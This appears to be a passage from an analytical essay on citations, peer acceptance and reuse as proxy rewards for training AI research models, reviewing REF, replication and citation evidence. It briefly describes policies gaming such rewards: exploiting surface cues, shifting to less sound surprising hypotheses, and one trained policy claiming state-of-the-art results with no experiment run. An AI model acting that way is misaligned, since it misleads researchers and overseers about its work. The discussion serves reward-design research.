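# Citations, acceptance and downstream adoption as proxy rewards for research quality

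## Rewarding research by how it is received

A reception signal is any record of how researchers respond to one another's work, such as citing a paper, accepting or rejecting it for a conference, posting about it, voting it up on a forum, or building software on its code. Universities and funders have long used citation counts to help judge research, and AI developers have recently begun using them to score the output of AI systems that do research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used its predictions to train another model to propose research ideas. Whether this works depends on how closely reception follows quality, and on whether the two stay linked once a model is trained to score well on reception.

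Developers need such scores because they train these systems with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and here it proposes ideas or writes papers. People score slowly and training needs a great many scores, so developers often collect a limited set of human judgements and use them to train a reward model. The reward model scores or compares outputs, and developers use its scores to train the policy. When developers cannot measure what they want at scale, they have to use another score instead, called a proxy reward. Predicted citations, for example, are a proxy reward for the quality of an idea.

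### What a program can check, and what it can't

Mathematics and code often need no such proxy. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, or pass a formal proof through a checker. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks "crisp" when success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. "Fuzzy" tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to supervise (anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus). The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, contains many of these.

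Their main reason is that the quantity of interest can't be measured directly. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful system would act against people's intentions once deployed, and nobody can safely deploy it to find out. Researchers instead test weaker models, run honesty evaluations or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, then judge how far the results apply to a system that may not exist yet. The evidence is also hard to combine. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

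This doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to move a single metric. Ordinary empirical science needs more interpretation, but further experiments settle many of its disputes. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as a threat model or an overall safety strategy, by little more than thinking and arguing, and Carlsmith considers their record at this fairly weak. He puts a good deal of alignment work in the empirical group and is reasonably optimistic about automating it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) fits that view. It covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and it warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Developers would most want a substitute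 for checking in open-ended research.

### The appeal of reception signals

Reception signals exist for conceptual work as much as for code. They are plentiful and cost a developer almost nothing, since researchers cite and vote for their own purposes. *CausalCite* (2023) uses a citation graph with 206 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 labelled pairs from 2.1 million papers without asking experts to label any.

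They also pool many judges. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (2013) compares citing to the judgement of a crowd, and *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) gives the statistical version of the argument: people cite for all sorts of reasons, some of them poor, but over enough citations the imperfections may average out. A crowd is only accurate, however, if its members judge independently. Suppose each of $n$ judges errs with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

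$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the correlation between judges is $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand judges provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and a million provide barely more. Some correlation seems certain, because citing authors read each other's reference lists and attend the same conferences.

A more basic worry is that reception is the combined approval of many people, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that approval does not establish correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks. Training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. But some reception comes from people who tried to use the work, and a method that fails for them should lose users. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of iteration has corrected errors in physics over time, but find it less effective in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.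 They do not think alignment can rely on it, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to a dangerous deployment before anyone finds the mistake.

### Soundness, importance and usefulness

Academics tend to define research quality without citations. They usually settle on rigour, originality and significance, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). In *Co-existing Notions of Research Quality*, Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues (2019) trace a very similar list to the philosopher Michael Polanyi in the 1960s, and find it in later interviews with senior researchers and in a study of how panels review grant applications.

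A reward can treat research quality as having three parts, which are soundness, importance and usefulness. Soundness is whether a work's claims are true and supported by its evidence. Importance is how much the claims would change the field if they were true. Originality mostly falls under importance, since a claim that everyone already accepts changes little. Usefulness is whether others can build on the work or apply it.

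The same paper can rate very differently on each part. Imagine a paper that reports a lie detector for language models, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and picks out false statements with 99% accuracy. The result would matter a great deal if true, so the paper's importance is high. But if the same statements appeared in both the training data and the test data, and the classifier had memorised them, the paper's soundness is very low. It may still be useful if it comes with a good dataset.

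Reception measures none of these directly. In 1983 Martin and Irvine distinguished how well research was done and how much it contributed to the advance of knowledge from its impact, meaning its actual influence on surrounding research at a given time. *How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013) repeats this distinction. Citations reflect impact rather than the other two, and a paper can have a lot of impact for reasons that have little to do with merit.

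### What reception depends on

The causal picture is simple enough to write down:

$$R = f(Q, T, A, P, D, \varepsilon)$$

$R$ is the reception of a paper, $Q$ its quality (all three parts), $T$ its topic, $A$ the status of its authors, $P$ its presentation, $D$ its timing, and $\varepsilon$ chance. A developer can observe $R$ but wants to know $Q$. According to *Citation models and research evaluation* (2022), the fundamental problem in research evaluation is that nobody can observe $Q$. Researchers can therefore validate citations only against other imperfect judgements of quality, such as expert ratings.

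There is evidence that citations depend on quality as well as on other factors. *Citations in Software Engineering* (2019) summarises a systematic review in which a paper's rigour was among the stronger predictors of its citations, along with the journal's impact factor, the number of authors, visibility and international cooperation. *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013) finds that the author's reputation dominates a paper's yearly citation rate while the paper still has few citations. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) notes that early citations predict later ones. That would happen if good papers keep finding readers, but also under cumulative advantage, where attention already received brings more attention, whatever the paper's quality.

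Citation counts depend partly on a paper's publication date and topic. The literature doubles about every 17 years, so later papers have more potential citers, but very recent ones have had no time to be cited. Papers in crowded areas also have more potential citers. Citation counts are extremely skewed as well. If papers gathered citations at random at one common rate, the variance would roughly equal the mean, but in most of the data that *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* examines, even the standard deviation is far larger than the mean. A reward based on raw counts would mostly reflect a handful of famous papers, which is one reason to train on comparisons or broad categories.

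A policy rewarded for citations can exploit surface cues, which are features that predict a paper's reception without bearing on its quality. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) cites work that found correlations below 0.2 between citations and "non-scientific features" of papers, which means that each such feature accounts for less than 4% of the variation. That is small for someone ranking existing papers, but a policy can easily change a title or swap in a popular keyword, while making a claim sounder takes experiments.

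The inputs also affect one another. Good researchers tend to become well known, so a correction that removes everything associated with author status will also remove some of the effect of quality.

### From publication to policy

Suppose the lie-detector paper comes from a well-known laboratory, covers a popular research topic, and is cited by eighty papers in its first two years. Some of them use its dataset, many mention it in a list of related work, and three point out the overlap between its training and test data. A citation count gives all eighty the same weight, so the three criticisms raise the paper's score.

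Next someone turns the count into a label, usually by matching two papers from the same field and period and recording which was cited more. Here the unsound paper is matched with a careful one, with nine citations, which shows that such detectors fail on new subjects. Matching removes much of the influence of topic and date, but author status, presentation and luck still affect the label, and the unsound paper ranks first. The citation window, the period after publication in which citations are counted, can also distort the label. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used counts from March 2026 and excluded papers published after December 2024, because very recent papers often have artificially low counts.

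The reward model then learns to predict the label from text, which in the system of Tong and colleagues is mainly titles and abstracts. No abstract mentions that its test data leaked, so the reward model cannot learn to penalise the flaw. It can learn that claims of 99% accuracy and certain topic words go with citations. At best it estimates $E[R \mid \text{text}]$, the average reception of papers with similar text, which mixes quality with everything else that can be inferred from the text.

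Last comes the policy. In the method that both groups use, the policy writes several ideas for one prompt, and the training procedure converts each idea's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four ideas score 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, and the last one is ahead only because of a catchier title. The advantages are about −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth, exactly as they would be for scores of 3, 3, 3 and 5. Because the size of the gap makes no difference, a trivial surface cue can set the direction of an update, and the effect accumulates if the reward model consistently gives higher scores for that cue. Kale and colleagues print one idea from their trained policy, a proposed design for telling real faces from fakes. It includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although no experiment had been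 run.

### Five signals and their delays

The signal a developer chooses determines how long they wait for labels and which part of quality the labels reflect most. The delays in this table are approximate and vary widely by field.

| Signal | Usual delay | Closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | One to several years | Influence on later research, which overlaps with importance and usefulness |
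| Acceptance by a conference or journal | A few months, often longer at journals | Whether a few reviewers find the paper sound and interesting on reading it |
| Altmetrics: counts of online attention, such as posts, news stories, saves and downloads | Days to weeks | Visibility |
| Karma: the weighted sum of votes on a forum post | Hours to days | Approval among the forum's members |
| Reuse, including method uptake: others actually using a technique, as opposed to citing its paper | Months to years | Usefulness |

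Citation counts measure different things over different periods. *Citations* (2016) distinguishes short-term citations, which reflect activity at the research front, from long-term citations, which go to established knowledge. A one-year window therefore rewards somewhat different papers than a ten-year window. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) suggests that altmetrics align only loosely with what specialists in a field mean by quality, and more closely with the concerns of funders and policymakers.

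The quick signals mostly arrive before anyone has had time to use the work, so they are worst at measuring soundness. Of these signals, acceptance comes closest to measuring it, but reviewers work largely from the manuscript, where a leak like the one in the lie-detector paper may not be visible. A lack of response is even harder to interpret. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* points out that an uncited publication can be judged not very useful only if we know that many people have read it. The same applies to a post without votes or a code release without users.

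## Citation counts and expert judgement

One way to test citations as a proxy for research quality is to have experts read and grade papers, then see whether higher-graded papers have more citations. The largest such comparisons use the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics grade work that universities submit. Two panel members read each paper and agree on a grade for its originality, significance and rigour, from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading). The grades help determine how about £2 billion of funding is distributed each year, so the panels have reason to take care, although each assessor had about 370 outputs to score in 2021.

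### Grades for single papers

HEFCE, which then funded English universities, matched 149,670 outputs from the 2014 Research Excellence Framework with their citation counts. Its report *The Metric Tide* (2015) gives a rank correlation of 0.25 between citation counts and the grades given by expert panels, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for papers from 2008 but only 0.15 for papers from 2013, which had little time to gather citations.

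Among the 2008 papers, the median 4* paper had 40 citations, the median 3* paper 17 and the median 2* paper 8. The groups still overlap a lot. HEFCE tried predicting a 4* grade for every paper with at least 41 citations. About half of these predictions were correct, roughly twice the success rate of picking papers at random, and the rule missed half of the 4* papers. In computer science 70% of the predictions were correct, but the rule found only a third of the 4* papers.

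*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* uses grades from the 2021 exercise for 87,739 journal articles, all with at least two years to gather citations. It takes the logarithm of each count, $\ln(1+c)$, and divides it by the average for the article's field and year. The correlation with grades was positive in all 34 fields, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57. Physics, chemistry, biology and medicine had consistently high correlations and the arts and humanities had the lowest, with mathematics in between at 0.35. But Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) report in *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* that dividing by a field average can make counts a weaker indicator of quality when all the articles come from a single field.

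Average grades rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of citations. The average grade therefore rose about as much from 10 to 100 citations as from 100 to 1,000, which is a reason to train on log citations. But no field had all of its 25 most cited articles graded 4*, and in most fields even an extremely highly cited article was likely to receive a lower grade.

These correlations may not hold when citations are used as a reward. Academics submit what they consider their best work, and 84% of the articles in 2021 received 3* or 4*. This narrow range of quality tends to lower the correlation, but 11 of the 34 panels could consult citation data when two assessors disagreed, which tends to raise it. The 2021 comparison also leaves out conference papers, where much AI research appears. In 2014, only 72% of computer science submissions were journal articles, compared with 99% in physics.

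### What a correlation means for a pair of papers

If a reward model learns from matched pairs, a developer needs to know how often the more cited paper is the better one. Suppose that quality and log citations are jointly normal with correlation $r$. For two papers drawn at random, the difference in quality and the difference in log citations are then jointly normal with the same correlation. After rescaling, the first difference is $X$ and the second is $rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(X, Y)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences have opposite signs only when it falls in one of two wedges, each with angle $\arccos(r)$, so the probability that the more cited paper is better is

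$$1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

This gives 60% at $r = 0.3$, 67% at $r = 0.5$ and 75% at $r = 0.7$, compared with 50% for a coin toss. HEFCE's correlation for computer science papers from 2008 was 0.48, which corresponds to about 66%. If the grades are treated as correct, roughly one label in three would be wrong.

A developer can get cleaner labels by keeping only pairs with a large gap in citations. If the gap is $d$ standard deviations of log citations, the probability that the more cited paper is better becomes

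$$\Phi\left(\frac{rd}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $r = 0.5$, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives 53% and a gap of 2 gives 79%. The second figure may be optimistic, because cumulative advantage can produce very large gaps between papers of similar quality.

### Why institutions show higher correlations

Defenders of citation metrics often quote correlations of 0.7 to 0.9, far above HEFCE's figures. Most of these correlations come from comparing whole departments or universities. Traag and Waltman (2018) did this for the 2014 exercise in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*. For each institution in each field, they compared the share of papers graded 4* with the share among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year.

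| Field | Single papers from 2008 (HEFCE) | Institutions (Traag and Waltman) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Physics | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Economics | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Computer science | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The columns use different citation measures and different types of correlation, so small differences between them mean little. The large increases are what we would expect from averaging. One paper gets lucky and another is overlooked, and across a hundred papers these errors mostly cancel, while real differences between institutions remain. Let $B$ be the variance in quality between institutions, $W$ the variance in quality within them, and $E$ the variance of the errors that make citations depart from quality. If the errors are independent, the correlation between average quality and average log citations over $n$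 papers is

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/n}{B + (W+E)/n}}.$$

Suppose the correlation between citation counts and quality is 0.3 for single papers, and a tenth of the variance in quality is between institutions. With 100 papers per institution, the correlation between institutional averages is 0.72. But if 5% of the error variance is shared by all of an institution's papers, perhaps because its researchers work on a fashionable topic, the correlation is only 0.39.

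Shared errors may partly explain why averaging appears to help so little in computer science. The database that Traag and Waltman used covered only 61% of computer science submissions, compared with 95% in physics, and a department that publishes mainly in venues outside the database will look worse on all of that work.

Institution size explains some of the highest published correlations. If a study compares an institution's total citations with its total number of 4* papers, both totals grow with the size of the institution. Traag and Waltman simulated two unrelated quality measures, multiplied both by institution size, and got correlations of 0.7 to 0.8. In mathematics, the correlation between citations and 4* papers was 0.96 for totals and 0.39 for shares.

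A reward has to score one output at a time, so the figures for single papers are the relevant ones. The 0.86 for physics departments doesn't show that a reward will rank two physics papers correctly.

Training involves a different kind of averaging. Which papers were lucky usually can't be predicted from their text, so a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs gives scores that reflect much less luck than a single citation count does. But averaging doesn't remove errors shared by papers with similar text, such as those caused by the popularity of their topic. It also doesn't reveal flaws that don't show in the text, like the leaked test data in the lie-detector paper.

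### When the experts disagree

The correlations may be low because the experts' grades are unreliable. If two experts can't agree about a paper, no citation count can closely match both their grades.

In two experiments, Italy's research evaluation agency had samples of 9,199 and 7,667 articles scored both by reviewers and by a formula that combined citations with a measure of the journal's standing. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018) reanalysed the results in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* and found at most weak agreement between the two scores in every area of the hard sciences, engineering and life sciences. They concluded that metrics should not replace reviewers for individual articles.

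Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, used 4,560 papers from the second experiment to measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other. Two reviewers each scored a paper from 3 to 30. Predictions of the first reviewer's score were typically off by about 3 points, whether they were based on citations or on the second reviewer's score. The two analyses are compatible, because citations can agree weakly with a reviewer and still predict that reviewer's score about as well as another reviewer does. Neither analysis measures how well citations track quality itself, which is what a developer wants to know.

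With two ratings per paper it is possible to estimate this, given some strong assumptions. Suppose each rating is the paper's merit plus a random error. The correlation between two raters, $\rho$, is then the share of the variance in ratings that comes from merit, and the errors pull down the correlation between ratings and citations:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}.$$

*The Assessment of Science* (Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki, 2013) applied a model of this kind to 716 biomedical papers funded by the Wellcome Trust. Two experts had scored each paper independently within six months of publication, before citations could influence their scores much. The experts' scores correlated at 0.36 with each other and at 0.38 with citations about six years after publication. The corrected correlation between citations and merit is $0.38/\sqrt{0.36} \approx 0.63$, which raises the pairwise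 accuracy from 62% to 72%.

Under the same model, one expert's score has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ with merit, so a citation count predicts merit about as well as one expert does. The average of three experts' scores would do better, with a correlation of 0.79. A developer with a modest budget might therefore use citations for most of the training data and reserve expert panels for checking the reward.

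The correction assumes that raters' errors are independent of each other and of whatever distorts citations. Journal prestige violates both assumptions. The experts' scores correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (its average citations per paper) than with each other (0.48 against 0.36). In a second, larger set of papers, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki compared those with 90 to 110 citations and found that experts rated them "exceptional" about ten times as often if the journal's impact factor was above 20 as if it was below 10. Journals affect citations too. Among 4,532 papers that each appeared in two journals, the two versions' citation counts differed by an average factor of 1.9, although the content was the same.

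If prestige influences both experts and citing authors, the model will count some of its effect as merit. When Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki controlled for impact factor, the correlation between experts' ratings and the correlation between ratings and citations both fell to 0.15. The corrected correlation between citations and merit is then $0.15/\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$, which means the more cited paper is the better one in 63% of pairs. This is probably too low for papers in general, because good journals do select better papers to some extent, and the control removes that effect too. The true correlation plausibly lies between 0.39 and 0.63, but the data don't settle it, since the confidence interval around the lower estimate alone runs from about 0.15 to 0.67.

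Any other bias that experts share would also count as merit. HEFCE found that in computer science and three other fields, papers submitted by women were less likely to receive 4* than papers with the same metrics submitted by men. The data can't show whether the panels were biased or the metrics missed something. A high correlation between raters would not rule out a shared bias.

### Which part of quality the grades reflect

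A REF grade combines rigour, originality and significance, so a correlation with the grade doesn't show which of the three is responsible. Suppose a grade weights soundness and importance equally, the two are unrelated, and citations correlate at 0.6 with importance and not at all with soundness. Citations would still correlate at 0.42 with the grade, which is typical of the better results above. A reward could therefore pass this check without measuring whether a paper's claims are true.

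Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) reviewed several decades of work in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* and concluded that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations. They found no evidence that citations reflect other parts of research quality, such as soundness, originality or value to society.

A later survey, *Citation metrics covary with researchers' assessments of the quality of their works*, is somewhat more favourable. It compares citation counts with authors' ratings of their own papers for solidity, originality, scientific importance and societal impact. All four ratings had a statistically significant correlation with citations. The correlation was highest for scientific importance, but still not very strong. The result for solidity is weak evidence that citations track soundness, since authors may think better of a paper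 once others have cited it, and those who are proud of a paper may rate it highly on everything.

More ratings of the same kind would not resolve this, because experts who read only the manuscript can miss the same flaws as the people citing it. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, instead compared citations with replication results and errors in reported statistics.

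## Citation counts and whether findings hold up

Researchers can reproduce a finding by rerunning the original analysis on the original data, or replicate it by asking the same question with new data. The lie-detector paper's result would reproduce but not replicate. Rerunning its code would give 99% accuracy again, because the leaked statements would still be in the test data, but the accuracy would drop on new statements. Replication is therefore the better test of soundness, although an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure.

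Published findings often fail to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The work was part of SCORE, a US-funded project on the credibility of social science. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Other criteria gave rates from 29% to 75%, so a single failure doesn't prove a claim false. But soundness clearly varies a lot among published papers, and citations could in principle reflect that variation.

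### More citations for findings that failed

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to 80 studies from three earlier replication projects. Of these, 41 appeared in psychology journals, 18 in economics journals, and 21 in *Nature* or *Science*. Half of the 80 had replicated. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That gap is large, since the average paper received between 6 and 10 citations a year in the sampled economics journals and about 40 in *Nature* or *Science*.

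The press release wrongly stated that papers that can't be replicated are "cited 153 times more". The figure is a difference in the number of citations, not a ratio.

Two other measures showed the same pattern. Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Papers also had fewer citations when their replications recovered more of the original effect. Full recovery was associated with about 85 fewer citations than no recovery, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

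The citation gap remained after the replication projects reported their results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked roughly 2,000 later citations of the papers that had failed to replicate and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure, so critical citations can't account for the gap. Some of the other 88% may have had no failure to acknowledge, because each project usually tested one result per paper and the citation may have been for a different result.

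Giving more weight to citations from influential papers would have made little difference in these data. Papers that cited a failed finding had 25.6 citations themselves on average, compared with 23.7 for papers that cited a finding that replicated. Papers citing replicated findings were 6 percentage points more likely to appear in an indexed journal, but among papers in indexed journals, the two groups had similar journal impact factors.

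### Why interesting findings might fail more often

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept less reliable results when they are interesting. Interesting papers would then attract more citations and also fail to replicate more often. They say that they can't test this explanation and that their results are not evidence of causation.

Surprising claims would fail more often even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, let $1-\beta$ be the chance of detecting a true effect, and let $\alpha$ be the chance of a positive result when there is no effect. The share of positive results that are true is

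$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

With $1-\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, 94% of statistically significant findings are true when half of the tested hypotheses are true, but only 64% are when a tenth of the hypotheses are true. A field that tests unlikely hypotheses will therefore publish more false findings, and the unlikely hypotheses that seem to be confirmed are the ones people talk about. Dougherty and Horne found some support for this in the psychology project, where findings that raters considered more surprising replicated less often, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive.

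Selection by journals could also produce the pattern. Suppose that interest and soundness are unrelated among submitted papers, and that a journal scores each paper on the sum of the two, with some error, and accepts the top tenth. Very interesting papers can then get in with weaker evidence than less interesting ones usually need. If error makes up half the variance in the journal's scores, the correlation between interest and soundness among accepted papers is about −0.26.

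The same selection can hide a positive relationship. If interest and soundness correlate at 0.3 among submissions, they correlate at only about 0.04 among accepted papers. This is probably the best argument for citations here. Every paper in the replication projects had already passed review at a selective journal, whereas a policy's output has not passed any such review. Citations may separate sound from unsound work better across everything researchers write, but the replication projects contain no rejected papers, so they can't be used to test this.

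### Data with no gap

The psychology project on its own shows almost no difference in citations between studies that replicated and studies that didn't. *Revised*, by Arslan and Eleftheriadou, compared citations for 99 of the project's studies. The papers that failed averaged about 51 citations by 2015 and 90 by 2018, while the papers that replicated averaged about 47 and 86. The 2015 data are compatible with anything from a third fewer citations for replicable papers to nearly a third more. The original authors, who presumably knew how their own studies had fared, didn't cite the failed ones significantly less than the successful ones.

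Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant in psychology alone. Their overall result therefore seems to depend heavily on the 39 papers from economics, *Nature* and *Science*, only 15 of which failed to replicate. With so few papers, one or two heavily cited ones can change the average a lot. The gap persisted in dozens of alternative statistical models, but all of them used the same small set of papers.

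Dougherty and Horne used a larger collection of 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful, and found that citations did not predict which findings would replicate. The estimated relationship was slightly positive, but the data were about 13 times more probable under a model with no relationship than under a model with one. When they used citations as the only predictor, the estimate moved closer to zero, and citations did not improve predictions for studies left out of the fitting.

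It's not obvious which collection to trust more. The larger one includes projects in which researchers chose which studies to replicate, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left such projects out for that reason. Such choices will link citations to failure if researchers pick famous findings that look doubtful, or to success if they pick famous findings that look solid. The three projects behind the 80 studies had fixed rules for inclusion, but they cover fewer papers.

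Dougherty and Horne also tested two parts of soundness that can be checked without new experiments. They used results from the program statcheck, which recomputes the significance of a reported result from the other numbers given with it. About one in eight of 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles contained an error that changed whether a result counted as significant. Most of these errors made a result look significant when it was not.

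Articles with such an error had 52 citations on average, and those without had 47. The difference disappears in an analysis that accounts for the number of tests in each article, its year and its subfield. An article with more tests has more chances to contain an error, and it may have more citations for unrelated reasons. The strength of the statistical evidence was also nearly unrelated to citations across about 299,000 significant results. Dougherty and Horne describe the links between citations and quality as weak and inconsistent, which seems right. To detect reporting errors, a developer can run a checker on the policy's output instead of relying on citations.

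### How citations change after a failure

A longer citation window would help if researchers stopped citing findings that fail to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate. They modelled how citations to such papers usually rise and fall with age, then compared the citations after the failure with the number expected. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year instead of 24.1, a decline of 14%, and the shortfall grew over time.

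The papers served as their own comparison group, which avoids comparing famous papers with obscure ones. But other events could have caused part of the decline, such as criticism of the same finding elsewhere or a general loss of confidence in older methods. The immediate drop disappeared in one of the alternative models, but the growing shortfall remained in all of them.

Studies that compared failed replications with successful ones found less of a decline in citations. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, analysed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference not distinguishable from zero, and fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original study also cited the replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*,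 found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results of 95 replications from the same project. These results are consistent with a modest decline, because samples of this size could easily miss one of around 10%.

Even strong evidence against a finding seems to have a limited effect on how the finding is cited. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) examined four prominent multi-laboratory replications, each of which outweighed the earlier evidence. According to a summary by Clark and colleagues, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. A plain citation count adds the two together, so part of the correction is lost. Telling them apart requires reading the citing papers.

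A 14% decline would rarely change the label on a matched pair. In the model of Clark and colleagues, the logarithm of yearly citations varies between papers with a standard deviation of about 1.05. Take two papers at random and reduce the citations of one by 14%, which lowers its logarithm by 0.146. The probability that it now has fewer citations than the other is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.146}{1.05\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 54\%.$$

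Without the penalty it would be 50%. This calculation also assumes that all the counted citations came after the failure, which is usually not the case. The average paper in the data appeared around 2007 and its failed replication around 2017, so a citation window of two or even five years would have ended long before the replication failed.

Researchers respond far more strongly to retractions than to failed replications. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes evidence that they quickly stop citing retracted papers, and that papers on similar topics lose citations as well. One likely reason is that a journal attaches a retraction notice to the paper itself, while a failed replication is a separate article that a citing author has to find. A developer can remove retracted papers and papers known to have failed replication from the training data, but most papers are never tested this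 way.

### Machine learning and systems biology

Most of this evidence comes from psychology and economics, where an author can cite a result without using it. The little evidence from more technical fields is more favourable to citations. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) modelled how quickly papers gather citations instead of comparing totals at one date. Reproducible papers tended to have more citations in machine learning and medicine, with no clear relationship in other fields. Höpfl, Pleiss and Radde (2023) reported that reproducible computer models in systems biology also had more citations from 2013 to 2020.

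A plausible reason for the difference is that someone who wants to compare their method with an earlier one, or to extend a published model, has to get it working first. If it doesn't work, they will probably give up on it and cite another. In psychology, an author can build an argument on a finding that would fail to replicate, and writing the paper wouldn't reveal the problem.

However, these two studies measured reproducibility, and the lie-detector paper shows that a reproducible paper can be unsound. Other researchers can easily run its code and use it as a baseline, which brings citations. A link between citations and reproducibility is therefore better evidence that citations track usefulness than that they track soundness. The link might also arise because careful laboratories document their work well and have more readers. Comparing citations with replication on new data would be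 more informative for machine learning than either study.

### Asking people directly

Experts seem to know a good deal about soundness that citation counts don't reflect. SCORE asked people to predict which findings would replicate, using structured group discussions in one study and prediction markets in another. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports success rates of 76% and 78%, in a project where about half of the papers replicated. These figures are for the best-performing metric in each study, so they may be somewhat optimistic. They fit with the earlier prediction markets, in which experts doubted the papers with the most citations.

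Many researchers who cite a paper may have unstated doubts about it, and cite it only because it introduced a topic or because a reviewer would expect to see it. A developer can uncover those doubts by asking them whether the result would hold up in new data, which is rarely clear from a citation. This takes much more work than counting citations.

Predicting replication automatically has been harder. SCORE also tested three machine methods, and none was consistently effective. The Center for Open Science has since opened a competition for AI models on the same task. Developers who train a reward model to judge soundness from the text of papers should expect similar difficulty.

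Other proxies look no better than citation counts. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared measures of repeatability in the SCORE papers with other possible indicators of credibility and found a median absolute correlation of 0.08. If the formula for pairs applied here, an indicator with that correlation would identify the better paper about 53% of the time. Human and machine predictions of replication did better, with a median correlation of 0.23 with the outcomes. This result is weaker than the success rates above, partly because it includes the machine methods.

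### Consequences for a reward

In psychology, where most of the replications took place, highly cited papers were no more clearly sound than papers with few citations, so a high citation count doesn't establish that a paper is sound. But it would be a mistake for a developer to penalise highly cited work on the grounds that papers gain citations because they are false. The evidence for a citation gap comes mainly from 80 papers, larger collections don't show it, and it could have ordinary explanations that don't involve falsehood.

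Training on a signal unrelated to soundness can still reduce soundness if the policy can change what it proposes. Suppose a policy learns that surprising claims get higher predicted citations, and switches from hypotheses with a 50% chance of being true to hypotheses with a 10% chance. By the earlier calculation, the share of its positive results that are true falls from 94% to 64%, even if it runs every experiment honestly and reports every number correctly. If it can also choose which analyses to report, $\alpha$ rises above 0.05 and the share falls further.

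Unlikely hypotheses can be worth testing because the few that prove correct may matter a great deal. But a reward is flawed if it gives unconfirmed ones the same credit as confirmed ones. A developer can limit this problem by scoring soundness separately, with new data where possible and expert forecasts otherwise, and using predicted citations only to rank the work that passes.

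## What a citation means

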